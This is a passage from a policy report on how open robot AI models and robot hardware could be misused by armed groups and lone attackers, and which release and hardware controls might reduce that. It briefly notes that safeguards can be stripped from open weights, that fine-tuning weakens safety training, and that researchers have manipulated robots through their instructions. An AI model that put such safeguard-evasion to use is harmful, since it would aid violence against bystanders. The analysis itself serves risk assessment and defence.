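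A trial with people addresses the question of skill more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with some safeguards switched off. Both groups spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. They received no instruction, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts.

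Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. However, people with AI got further through the procedures on average, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%). When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from modestly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

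So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models were useless, though it does make a very large benefit unlikely, at least for novices using models from 2025.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the drone record, where tacit knowledge mattered so much. But over half of the people without AI learned to grow cells from online material alone, although experts had expected this to require a teacher. Some practical skills may therefore be easier to learn from videos than the history of drone training suggests, but learners need good equipment and the chance to fail safely many times, and few armed groups have both.

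The trial is better evidence about chatbots that coach drone pilots than about robot models. A novice using a robot model doesn't have to learn the movements, so the skill that held back many participants would matter less. They would still have to set up cameras, record good examples and find faults. The trial suggests that AI advice may help less with this hands-on work than test scores imply. Project Fetch found a much larger benefit, but its participants mainly needed to write programs.

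Both studies of people used models from 2025. Claude's progress with the robot dog in under a year shows how fast such results can go out of date, particularly for programming.

### Which groups would gain most?

An open robot model would help a group most if it had money, a steady supply of machines, somewhere to test them and a few technically able members, but too few operators, and if its enemies relied on jamming. Colombia's armed groups and the Mexican cartels come closest. They earn large sums from crime and have years of experience with drones, and the Colombian groups make some of their own parts. It is not publicly known whether they are short of pilots. If they have plenty, the main attraction would be machines that keep working when jammed.

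The separatists in Mali have a clearer shortage of operators, so they would benefit from running more drones per person, but their lack of aircraft would limit the gain. JNIM would probably gain less, since it already attacks often with simple methods and needs more aircraft. ISWAP depends on smuggled equipment and has carried out few attacks, so software would be a low priority.

The Houthis could probably make better use of a capable robot model than any of these groups, because they have engineers, factories and long-range aircraft. But an open release might add little to what they can do, because Iran could supply them with similar technology privately.

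People acting alone would gain more from a chatbot or coding agent than from a robot model, because those tools can do some of the work that colleagues would do in a group. A robot model would help them only once they had a suitable machine, a weapon and a private place to practise, and most known plotters never reached that stage.

An open model would help any of these groups only if it could navigate outdoors, run on a small onboard computer, and fail less often than a hastily trained pilot. Some current open models can run on such a computer, but none released in late 2026 is known to meet all three conditions. Today's releases therefore probably add little risk. The risk would rise sharply with an open model that could steer many kinds of cheap aircraft or vehicles, because the groups best placed to use it already own the machines.

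## Which ways of releasing models would reduce misuse?

A developer can choose which parts of a robot model to publish, when, and who may download them. It has to choose before release, because it can't recall the weights afterwards. It would probably hinder armed groups most by leaving out abilities that take a lot of data to add and by keeping the model on its own servers. A licence that forbids weapons would hinder them much less, because an insurgent has no reason to obey it.

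The most detailed proposal for robotics is the January 2026 paper by Righetti and Boulanin, which includes a way to score the risk of a release.

### How open robotics can lead to harm

Most directly, states and armed groups can reuse published software to add abilities such as visual navigation to weapons they already have. Righetti and Boulanin cite the use of Betaflight in Ukrainian attack drones and reports that the American and Chinese militaries have used Meta's open Llama models. They also cite earlier studies for the claim that the Islamic State used QGround, an open-source program for controlling drones. If true, this is a clearer case of the group using open-source code than anything investigators found in its workshops, but the paper gives no details.

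Open software can also help an attacker find a flaw in the code of someone else's robot and take control of it. Most users of ROS, a widely used set of open robot software, admit they invest too little in security. Foundation models add a further problem, because attackers can plant bad examples in public training data.

The history of drones doesn't support Righetti and Boulanin's broad claim that building a do-it-yourself mobile weapon is "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". ISWAP was motivated and well connected, yet it took at least 20 months to go from testing armed drones to using them, and most of the lone actors' plots that Dass examined failed.

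Their comparison with other sciences is more convincing. Preprint servers in biology and medicine screen submissions for dangerous material. Robotics has no such screening, and few engineering students learn that their work could be misused.

### Scoring a release

Righetti and Boulanin score a release by multiplying the likelihood of misuse by the severity of the harm, each on a scale from 1 to 3.

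| Likelihood of misuse | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

The likelihood of misuse depends partly on how finished the work is. A theoretical paper needs years of further work before anyone can use it for harm, whereas a tested software package with good documentation may be "misuse-ready". Likelihood also depends on the subject, since research on swarms is more useful to an attacker than research on surgical robots. The severity of the harm depends on who or what could suffer, how far the harm could spread and whether it could happen repeatedly.

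Praxis-1, for example, is an open model for handling objects. Its documentation and fine-tuning code make misuse easier, but armed groups rarely lack people for manual work and the robots are expensive, so a likelihood of 1 seems fair. Severity is also 1, because a slow machine in one room can do limited damage. Multiplying the two gives a score of 1. A more cautious assessor might give 2 for both, for a score of 4, which is a medium risk that calls for some precautions.

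A tested package that steers fast vehicles or aircraft outdoors and runs on cheap machines scores 9. Likelihood is 3 because several armed groups already own suitable machines, and severity is 3 because the machines could travel far and the group could repeat the attack. Even if the difficulty of outdoor testing lowers likelihood to 2, the score is 6, which is still high risk.

The same team could publish only a paper about its navigation method and withhold the code and weights, which might lower the likelihood to 1 and the score to 3. But the matrix's grid labels a 3 as medium, while the key underneath lists scores from 1 to 3 as low. The key also puts 6 in both the medium and high bands.

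The matrix has bigger problems than the labels. Its scores are only rankings, so a 9 doesn't mean nine times the danger of a 1. It also doesn't account for what people can already get elsewhere. New software that only follows a set route would score high, but withholding it would change little because free autopilots have done this for years. A developer should therefore also estimate marginal risk.

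Once the risk has been scored, the developer can accept it, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or pass the problem on by warning colleagues or the government. Righetti and Boulanin want outsiders to take part in the scoring, because a company that profits from a release may judge the risk differently from the people the release could hurt.

### The four-part roadmap

The first part of the roadmap is education. Universities would teach the risks of misuse in ordinary robotics courses, because students tend to see separate ethics classes as unrelated to engineering. The second part is incentives. For example, funders could require a risk assessment, and journals could count a good one as a scientific contribution. Awards would be the cheapest incentive to set up.

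The third part is moderation. Conferences and preprint servers would screen high-risk papers, and code repositories would limit access to some files. Professional bodies would sort robotics work into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratories, and keep a record of real cases of misuse. That record may be the most useful idea in the paper. Nobody has publicly documented an armed group using an open robot model, but without a systematic search it is hard to know whether that means such misuse is rare.

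The last part is red lines, meaning uses that the profession agrees to rule out. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, have signed an open letter calling for rules against arming general-purpose robots. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain widely divided, so broader agreement will be hard to reach.

Righetti and Boulanin call for a change of culture more than for new laws. Their plan would affect armed groups only indirectly, by changing what roboticists publish. It would probably take years, which is too slow for a developer with a model ready for release.

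### Seven precautions

The table shows the estimated effect of each precaution on an organised armed group and on a person acting alone. The estimates assume that no other developer has published an equally good model. If one has, most of these effects shrink to almost nothing.

| Precaution | Organised armed group | Person acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Short delay | Short delay |
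| Identity checks before download | Little effect | Could deter, and leaves a record |
| Licence that forbids weapons | Almost no direct effect | Almost no direct effect |
| Leaving out abilities or data | Could prevent or delay use | Could prevent use |
| Training the model to refuse | Little effect if the group has an engineer | Could deter or delay |
| Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning | Some delay at best, unproven | Could prevent use, unproven |
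| Access only through the developer's servers | Prevents offline use | Prevents offline use and may expose the user |

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps and watches for misuse before taking the next step. The release of Praxis-1 was similar in that three partner companies had it about two months before everyone else, though Runway doesn't describe the gap as a safety measure.

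A two-month delay would hardly have mattered to armed groups that took most of a year or longer to start attacking with drones. Watching for misuse during those two months wouldn't reveal much either, because chosen partners are not the people most likely to misuse a model, and a group that obtained it on the first day would probably still be learning how to use it.

A delay is more useful if someone plans to use the time, such as an army that tests its defences against the new model. The drawback is that universities and small companies have to wait while the chosen partners get a head start.

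Some releases sound staged but are open to everyone. NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, an open model for humanoid robots, as "early access" in April, but anyone could download it from Hugging Face, and its licence allowed commercial use. The label described the state of the product and didn't limit who could have it.

### Identity checks before download

Companies that make DNA to order already ask customers who they are and what they want it for. Righetti and Boulanin suggest similar checks for high-risk robot software. Users would prove their identity through a trusted source and say how they plan to use the files.

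Existing checks are much weaker. NVIDIA requires users to share their contact information before they can download one of its models from Hugging Face. This information is useful for sending updates, but because users type it in themselves, it is weak evidence of who they are.

A proper check might deter someone planning an attack alone who fears leaving a trail. It would also give investigators a lead after an attack. But the Islamic State's buyers used real companies and invented names, and the Copenhagen driver who bought drone parts for Basil Hassan could presumably have passed a check under his own name.

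Identity checks also stop working once one approved user shares a copy of the model, because anyone else can then get it without being checked. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 explicitly allow such sharing, so a developer who relies on identity checks needs a stricter licence as well, and that licence only helps if users follow it.

Honest users would lose a lot. Students without a university account and researchers in sanctioned countries might not qualify for access, and small projects would struggle to review applications. Just Security, discussing export controls on open models in general, warns that identity checks would mean "destroying the core of open access" while doing little to prevent domestic misuse.

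### Licences that forbid weapons

A licence can ban weapons or require users to follow an ethics policy. Righetti and Boulanin explain in IEEE Spectrum that such terms give a developer grounds to cut off access, refuse updates, or sue or blacklist users who break them. Boston Dynamics already forbids customers to arm its robots.

These threats work on people with something to lose, such as a company that sells robots. It can't easily ignore a lawsuit, so a weapons ban might stop it from selling a ready-made armed product that a group could then buy. The group itself is out of legal reach. NVIDIA's licence, for example, sends disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County in California, which have little power over a workshop on an island in Lake Chad. A ban also differs little in practice from ArduPilot's pledge, which didn't stop Ukraine from using the software in 2025.

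NVIDIA, one of the largest publishers of open robot models, has been removing restrictions. Its open model licence of October 2025 ended the rights of users who disabled a safeguard without replacing it with a similar one. Users also had to follow NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* terms, which ban illegal uses such as unlawful surveillance but don't mention weapons.

The version that NVIDIA (2026) issued in April has neither condition, and the company can't revoke it for misuse. Users still have to obey export and sanctions law, which would apply to them anyway. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use another permissive licence, OpenMDW-1.1, for future GR00T releases.

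The change makes work easier for legitimate developers, who often combine code from many sources and need compatible licences. A weapons ban can also exclude users whom many people would want to help, such as an army defending its country. The old terms would hardly have stopped an insurgent, so removing them probably adds little risk from armed groups, but it takes away a legal tool that NVIDIA could have used against a careless company.

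### Leaving out abilities or data

A developer can train a model without the data that teaches a dangerous ability, or publish a less capable version. But other people can add the ability back by fine-tuning.

*Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites an example from biology. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on proteins from a kind of virus that infects humans. The work may well have been harmless, since gene therapy uses the same kind of virus, but it shows how quickly users can extend a model beyond what its developer chose to include.

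Whether the same would happen with a robot model depends on how much data it takes to add the missing ability. GR00T 2 can learn a new tabletop task from a few minutes of demonstrations, so leaving out one such task would achieve nothing. Xiaomi needed thousands of hours of recordings to adapt a model to a new type of robot. Few armed groups could collect that much data for fast outdoor driving or flight, and even fewer have the computers and engineers to use it.

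Most open robot models already leave these abilities out because their developers wanted robots that handle objects. Continuing to leave them out would hinder armed groups more than any of the other changes to the published files. It could delay a group by years or lead it to give up.

The precaution is weaker against groups with a state sponsor, because the sponsor might supply the missing data or a complete system. Other people's datasets could also replace some of the missing data. Thousands of hours of pavement driving data are already public, although they come from small, slow robots. The precaution would hinder people who build rescue vehicles, farm machines and delivery robots, because they need the same abilities that the developer leaves out.

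### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a language model to refuse by giving it examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. This can work in a robot if a language model does the planning. According to Gong and colleagues, language models usually serve as a robot's planning module, which breaks a person's goal into steps. The person states the goal in words, sometimes with a reason, so the planner has information it can use to decide whether to refuse.

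A network that outputs movements has much less information about its task. Its cameras can't show what is in a closed box, and if a person has done the planning, the network receives only instructions such as "drive to the gate", without the purpose behind them.

Refusing is also harder to define for a machine that moves. A language model can write that it won't help, but a movement network has to output commands for the wheels or joints, so its developers would have to decide which commands count as a refusal. They could make the robot stand still, but a robot that stops halfway across a road or down a staircase may hurt someone.

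Experiments with AI-controlled robots have shown that refusals by planners are not reliable either. If a model's weights are open, people can also remove the safeguards altogether, and others can then download the altered copy.

Refusal training would therefore mostly stop people who use a model without modifying it and have no technical help. This would still be useful, because many lone actors fit that description. But it can also make a model refuse legitimate tasks. A model that avoids anything resembling violence may be useless to a butcher or a bomb-disposal team.

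### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, for example by weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before its release. In 2024 NTIA thought this might help but found that experts had only a limited understanding of how well the methods worked.

Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the change, according to research cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The report, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, calls for rules that go beyond a simple choice between open and closed.

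That is a bigger problem for robots than for chatbots. Most people use a chatbot without modifying it, but almost everyone who downloads a robot model has to fine-tune it to fit their machine. A safeguard would have to survive this ordinary fine-tuning before it could help against an attacker.

The safeguard would also have to distinguish legitimate fine-tuning from harmful fine-tuning. Someone training a model to drive a rescue vehicle across rubble might use the same recordings as someone training it to drive an armed vehicle, so a safeguard that blocked the second user would also block the first.

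If these difficulties could be solved, a lasting safeguard might stop a lone actor and delay a group with few engineers. A better-equipped group could keep trying to defeat it on its own computers.

### Access only through the developer's servers

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw a model after launch. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. No developer could do that with weights it had already published. But the shutdown also cut off every legitimate customer, including Americans the order was not meant to affect.

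For robots, keeping the model on a distant server has another advantage, because the robot then needs a connection that a jammer can cut. A group that opened an account under a false name would still not get a robot that resists jamming.

Legitimate users would have to accept delays and lost connections, which are inconvenient when using a chatbot but sometimes dangerous when a robot is moving. They would also have to send camera images from homes and factories to the developer. These drawbacks seem to outweigh the small reduction in risk for a model that folds laundry, but they may be reasonable for software that steers fast machines outdoors.

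One company's restraint achieves little if its competitors don't follow. The Centre for Future Generations points out that one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It proposes common standards under which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. Such standards would have to cover both American and Chinese developers.

### What developers do in 2026

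Open robot models currently come with few of these precautions. Runway's announcement of Praxis-1 doesn't discuss misuse. In it, the company says that American leadership in robotics depends partly on open models, and that hardware makers need to run, inspect and adapt a model on their own terms.

A model card, the page of technical information that accompanies a release, might be the natural place to discuss misuse. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) is the card for a model that makes a Unitree humanoid pick up an apple and put it down elsewhere. It describes the 402 demonstrations used for training and lists the area of deployment as "Global". In the card, NVIDIA asks developers to work with their own teams to make sure the model "addresses unforeseen product misuse". The main card doesn't mention weapons or refusal training.

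The general wording is probably enough for this model, since few armed groups would need a robot for tasks involving apples. It would not be enough for a model that could steer a fast vehicle. The documents show only what developers tell users, and developers may also assess misuse privately.

NVIDIA publishes GR00T's data, training recipes and tests as well as its weights, and argues that a model nobody can reproduce is "just a licensed black box". Publishing all of this is good scientific practice, but it also makes the model easier to misuse.

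### The case for openness

The benefits of open models are easier to document than the harm from open robot models. NTIA found that open weights let universities and non-profits do safety research without building their own model. Independent experts can also test a developer's claims. Most useful testing requires access to the weights, although that access isn't enough for a thorough inspection. Such testing matters for home robots because a hidden fault could injure people.

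Open models also help smaller companies compete. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to them, partly because they reduce the cost of AI (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group represents software companies and has an interest in the outcome, but robot start-ups do depend on models they could not afford to train.

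Just Security argues that closing American open models would shift the world towards Chinese ones without slowing China down. Little would probably change for armed groups, since they could download a Chinese model just as easily.

The argument that open models help defenders is weaker for robots than for software. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. In computer security, a model that finds a flaw can help to fix it, but a robot model can't repair physical defences in the same way. Defenders can still use an open robot model to learn how the robots behave and where they fail, which an army without its own AI laboratory would find hard to do with a closed model.

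These arguments make a strong case for publishing models that handle objects, which carry little risk and benefit many people. They are less persuasive for models that navigate outdoors at speed. A developer could let researchers inspect such a model under supervision without releasing it publicly.

### Government policy

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks instead. It accepted that nobody could reverse a release and that users could remove safeguards, but found the marginal risk unclear. The public safety chapter of its report covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not robots.

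Current policy is also permissive. An executive order of early June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day pre-release government review of advanced models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), advisers pressed for wording that ruled out mandatory licences for new models. The review covers only closed models, and the framework states that it doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

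That could change, because officials told AI companies in August that they were considering whether to include open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The government still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

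The more prominent debate in Washington is about China and has little to do with armed groups. It began with claims that Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions over Chinese open models as "on the table", and that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Tech Policy Press argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else.

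Even if the government extended its review to open models, it would probably miss most robot models. The executive order directs officials to test for advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that drives a vehicle well across rough ground may have none.

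## Which controls on robot hardware would reduce misuse?

Hardware controls can still work after a developer has published the weights of an open robot model, because a company usually has to build, sell and repair the machine that the model controls. Checks on who buys the larger robots, backed by control over spare parts, would probably hinder armed groups most. Limits built into the robot would prevent many accidents but fewer deliberate attacks.

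No armed group is known to have used a commercial legged robot or humanoid in an attack, so any estimate of these controls' effect has to be based on how the robots work, how companies sell them and what happened with drones.

### A smaller market than drones

Most of the available sales figures come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. *中国四足机器人，再现无人机的全球统治力* (彭, 2026) reports Counterpoint's figures for four-legged robots, and *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (DIGITIMES, 2026) gives Counterpoint's latest count of humanoid shipments.

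| Type of robot | Period | Shipments worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 2025 | 46,000 |
| Four-legged | First half of 2026 | about 35,000 |
| Four-legged | All of 2026, forecast | over 90,000 |
| Humanoid | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 |
| Humanoid | First nine months of 2026 | over 38,000 |

The humanoid figures are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance said that Chinese makers alone had shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts may differ because some leave out two-armed robots on wheels. Even with the highest humanoid figure, companies shipped only about 65,000 robots of both types worldwide in six months, or roughly 360 a day, while consumer drones sell in the millions.

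Robots also cost more. Unitree sells four-legged robots for education and entertainment for several thousand dollars, but specialised industrial models cost around 300,000 yuan (about $44,000), according to 彭. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan (about $24,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Some newer models are much cheaper.

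No company dominates the robot market the way DJI dominates the drone market. Unitree shipped 37% of four-legged robots in the first half of 2026, and three other Chinese companies brought the total to 76%. Five companies shipped 86% of humanoids. An agreement between fewer than ten companies would cover most of the market, which a limit adopted only by Unitree would not.

Robots are also harder to build and repair than quadcopters. A four-legged robot typically has twelve powered joints, each with an actuator that combines a motor, gears and a controller. Actuators make up more than 60% of a robot's manufacturing cost, according to *지난해 4족보행 로봇 시장, 중국이 90% 이상 장악* (권, 2026). A broken joint usually needs a matching part. A manager at the Chinese company Pudu Robotics told 彭 that the industry's network of specialist service firms is still developing. An armed group could strip some of its robots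 for parts to repair others, but it would then need to buy more robots.

Other parts are harder to control. Tools and electric bicycles use battery cells similar to those in robots, so restricting the cells would disrupt ordinary trade. Fewer companies supply onboard computers, and Unitree's wheeled-and-legged AS2-W runs on NVIDIA hardware (Udinmwen, 2026, *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*). But resellers can supply these computers separately from the robots, as they apparently did for the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia.

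This advantage may not last. Counterpoint expects the market for four-legged robots to grow by more than 60% a year and pass $10 billion in 2030. If sales grew by 60% a year from 90,000 robots in 2026, they would reach about 590,000 in 2030, and an unusual order would be much harder to spot.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, five robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree) and Open Robotics published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes about a year of discussion among the companies before they signed.

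Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* commits its signatories not to weaponize their advanced mobile robots or the software that makes such robots possible, or help others to do so. They also agree to review customers' intended uses "when possible". Finally, they agree to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization, though the letter doesn't name any or set a deadline.

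The letter has no enforcement clause. No outside body checks whether a signatory reviews its customers, and a company that breaks the pledge faces no penalty beyond bad publicity. The signatories accept that their pledge isn't enough and ask governments to prohibit misuse. Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, made the same request when the letter came out, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

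A company can make the pledge enforceable by writing it into its contracts. Boston Dynamics bans weapons in its terms of use and says it discusses intended uses with customers before the sale and stays in touch afterwards (RoboticsTomorrow, *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter*, 2022). This is practical for a company that sells expensive machines to businesses, but less so for Unitree, whose consumer robot dogs are sold on Amazon (Sun, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, 2026).

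Armed versions of Unitree's robots appeared both before and after the letter. A July 2022 video showed one firing a weapon, reportedly after a Russian hoverbike maker had fitted it out (Air Force Times (2022)). Two years after the letter, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots carrying rifles in exercises with Cambodia's army, according to the copy of Sun's article on ThreatBeat. In summer 2026, an armed version of the AS2-W reportedly took part in joint military drills.

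It is unclear whether Unitree broke its promise. The army may have bought ordinary robots and armed them itself, and the signatories wrote that they did not object to "existing technologies" that states use for defence. Unitree did not answer questions about the exercises or its agreements with the Chinese military from Kharon, a company that researches security risks in business. Either way, the review of customers' intended uses did not prevent Unitree's robots from being armed.

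Another signatory's open robot software, ROS, now supports the development of military robots through a version called ROS-M, according to Righetti and Boulanin. Its publishers, like ArduPilot's, can't stop others from building on their code.

The letter also leaves "weaponization" undefined. In October 2026 Unitree released a teaser for a "bodyguard" robot that intervenes to protect people (Landymore, 2026, *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*). A robot that physically stops an attacker may need no added weapon, so the pledge might not cover it.

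All of these cases involve states or publicity stunts. There is no known case in which the pledge delayed an armed group or reduced the number of robots it could get. The pledge may have discouraged some companies from selling armed robots, but nobody can measure that.

### Which limits survive a new model?

An owner who installs an open model usually replaces only the software that plans and chooses the robot's actions, and keeps the separate modules that control the motors. Replacing the original model removes any safeguard inside it, but limits in the motor-control software still apply because the new model's commands have to pass through that software.

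Software limits are harder to avoid on legged robots than on drones. Anyone can put a free, well-tested autopilot on a homemade drone, but a robot dog needs control software that fits its weight, joints and motors to stay on its feet. An owner who removes the manufacturer's software to escape its limits may end up with a robot that falls over. This obstacle is shrinking, though. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, credits Unitree's success in Western laboratories partly to its development kit and a strong open-source community.

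#### Signed firmware

Firmware is the stored software that runs a device's hardware. To sign it, the manufacturer uses a secret digital key to produce a code that matches one exact version of the software. The robot holds a public key that can verify the code but can't create a new one. If someone has changed the firmware, the check fails and the robot won't start or won't accept the update.

Signed firmware can stay in place when someone installs an open model, because the model runs as a separate program and doesn't need to alter the firmware. But a signature shows only who made the software and that nobody has changed it, not what the robot is for. The Islamic State bombed its enemies with quadcopters that ran the manufacturer's own software, so signatures alone would hardly have affected it. Signatures mainly help by making it harder to remove other limits, such as a speed cap.

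The dangers come from concentrating control in one key. If someone stole it, every robot of that model might accept a malicious update as genuine. Owners would also depend on the manufacturer for repairs, and its bankruptcy could leave thousands of robots with security flaws that nobody else could fix.

#### Remote disabling

A manufacturer can design a robot to stop working when it receives a command over the internet, but a group could avoid the command by keeping its robots offline. A stricter design gives each robot permission to operate for a limited time, such as 30 days, and requires it to contact the manufacturer for renewal. A robot kept offline then stops working when its permission expires.

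Either version can still work after a change of model if it is built into the firmware. The stricter one could reduce the scale of a group's attacks, or even prevent them, if the manufacturer knew which robots to disable. That is difficult to know, because a robot bought through a front company looks like any other customer's until it is misused. If investigators then traced it to a batch of 150, like the one that included a captured Islamic State drone, the manufacturer would have to choose between disabling the other 149 robots and letting the group keep using any others it had from that batch.

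The stricter design would also make robots unusable in mines, on ships and in disaster zones that have no reliable connection. A robot that loses power on a staircase could injure someone. Worst of all, whoever controlled the system could stop every robot at once. A hacker might do it for ransom, and a government might order it during a dispute with another country.

Companies that rent out robots already have a milder form of this control. According to 彭, manufacturers outside China mostly sell robots as a service, so the customer pays for continued use and support. A company needs no new technology to refuse to renew a suspicious contract, though it would still have to get its robot back.

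#### Geofences and usage logs

A geofence works much the same way on a robot as on a drone, but only if the robot's location is known. Satellite positioning is poor inside buildings, where many robots work, and a map built from the robot's own cameras may not show which country the robot is in. The drone geofences over Iraq and Syria had no measurable effect, and ground robots would be harder to exclude. Colombia's armed groups operate in ordinary cities, so a geofence that stopped their robots would also stop everyone else's.

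A geofence built into a robot's firmware can keep working after someone replaces the model. Its most promising use is to keep a warehouse robot in its warehouse, or a delivery robot off a motorway. That might make a stolen robot less useful, but it wouldn't restrict one that a group bought to use in an unrestricted area. Geofences also give whoever draws the map power over where people can work. A government could use a "security" zone to keep out journalists or aid workers.

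Usage logs record details such as the robot's location, its software version and the commands it received. A log in the motor controller would still record the robot's movements after the owner installed an open model, though it wouldn't show what caused the model to produce them. Investigators who recovered the robot could use the log to work out whether a person had been steering it.

A log's main benefit is attribution. It can't prevent the attack it records, but it could help police find the robot's previous owner or other members of a cell before they attack again. Uploading logs automatically would give earlier warning but greatly reduce privacy. A household robot has cameras in people's homes, and Perlo and colleagues warn that officials or company employees could use such data to follow people around the clock. Keeping a short, encrypted record on the robot would protect owners better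 than sending everything to the manufacturer.

#### A safety layer outside the model

The most robust technical limit is a separate controller between the AI model and the motors. It ideally has its own processor and sensors, checks each movement against fixed rules, and slows or blocks those that break them. Perlo and colleagues mention several established methods for this kind of check, including control barrier functions. A simple version limits how fast a robot can approach a person:

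approach speed ≤ *α* × (current distance − minimum distance)

The constant *α* sets how sharply the speed limit falls as the robot nears a person. If *α* is 1 per second and the minimum distance is half a metre, a robot 2.5 metres from someone can approach at up to 2 metres per second. At one metre, the limit falls to 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre the robot has to stop. The controller can enforce this limit without interpreting the model's instructions or identifying which model is running.

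A separate controller that limits a robot's speed and force could reduce the damage when someone manipulates the robot through its instructions. Researchers have manipulated robots this way, including a Clearpath vehicle and a Unitree robot dog, according to Gong and colleagues. Both manufacturers had signed the pledge.

A safety layer is much weaker against a deliberate attack that doesn't break its rules. It can stop a robot from charging at people, but a robot that carries a dangerous package slowly and keeps its distance looks like a delivery robot. A skilled group might also replace the controller, so the layer would delay such a group more than stop it. It would hinder people acting alone more, because few of them could rebuild the robot's controls and still have it walk.

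The layer creates smaller new dangers than the other technical controls because it needs no connection or central database. But dust on a sensor might still make a rescue robot stop in front of someone it was supposed to reach, and an emergency worker may need to override the limit. Manufacturers would have to decide who gets that override, and any copy of it could reach someone who would misuse it.

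### Can sellers check their buyers?

Seller checks seem to have hindered the Islamic State's unusual projects more than its quadcopter purchases. Robots fall between the two. A cheap robot dog from an online shop is an ordinary purchase, but an order for several heavy machines that can cross rubble usually involves a sales team, training and a delivery address.

About 14,000 of the four-legged robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were industrial models, according to 권. That is fewer than 80 a day worldwide. A seller could reasonably verify each company that ordered one, ask what it planned to do with the robot, and call back if the answer made little sense. Checking the buyers of the other 21,000 robots, many of which went to schools and hobbyists, would take more work and prevent less harm, since those robots tend to be small and carry light loads.

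Such checks could delay a group by forcing it to build a convincing front company or find a corrupt dealer. They could also limit how many robots it acquires, because ten orders attract more attention than one. They would probably not stop a well-funded group from getting a single robot. The Islamic State bought through real companies, and a second-hand buyer may never deal with the manufacturer.

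The checks could lead to discrimination. A nervous seller might refuse customers from poor or war-torn countries, including hospitals and mine-clearance teams that need robots more than most. Clear rules about which orders need further review would be fairer than leaving the decision to each salesperson.

### Registers and spare parts

A serial-number register would record each robot's first buyer and any later owners, as many countries do for cars. This would fill the kind of gap that ended the drone trace in Dubai. A register would be easier to set up while the market is small. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

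A register by itself mainly helps with attribution, since a group can buy in someone else's name. It would be more useful if manufacturers linked it to repairs. A service firm asked for twelve new leg joints could check whether the robot was stolen or had quietly been moved to another country. Refusing the parts wouldn't prevent the first attack but could make a long campaign harder to sustain. Armed groups in the Sahel already struggle to replace lost drones, and a damaged robot dog would be more expensive to replace than a quadcopter.

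This control still works when someone installs open weights, but only while independent parts are scarce. As cheap copies of actuators appear, manufacturers will lose their leverage, although farmers, schools and small companies will gain a cheaper way to keep their robots running. A register also records who owns each robot and where it is, so only a court or a small group of investigators should be able to search it.

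### Export rules on robots and components

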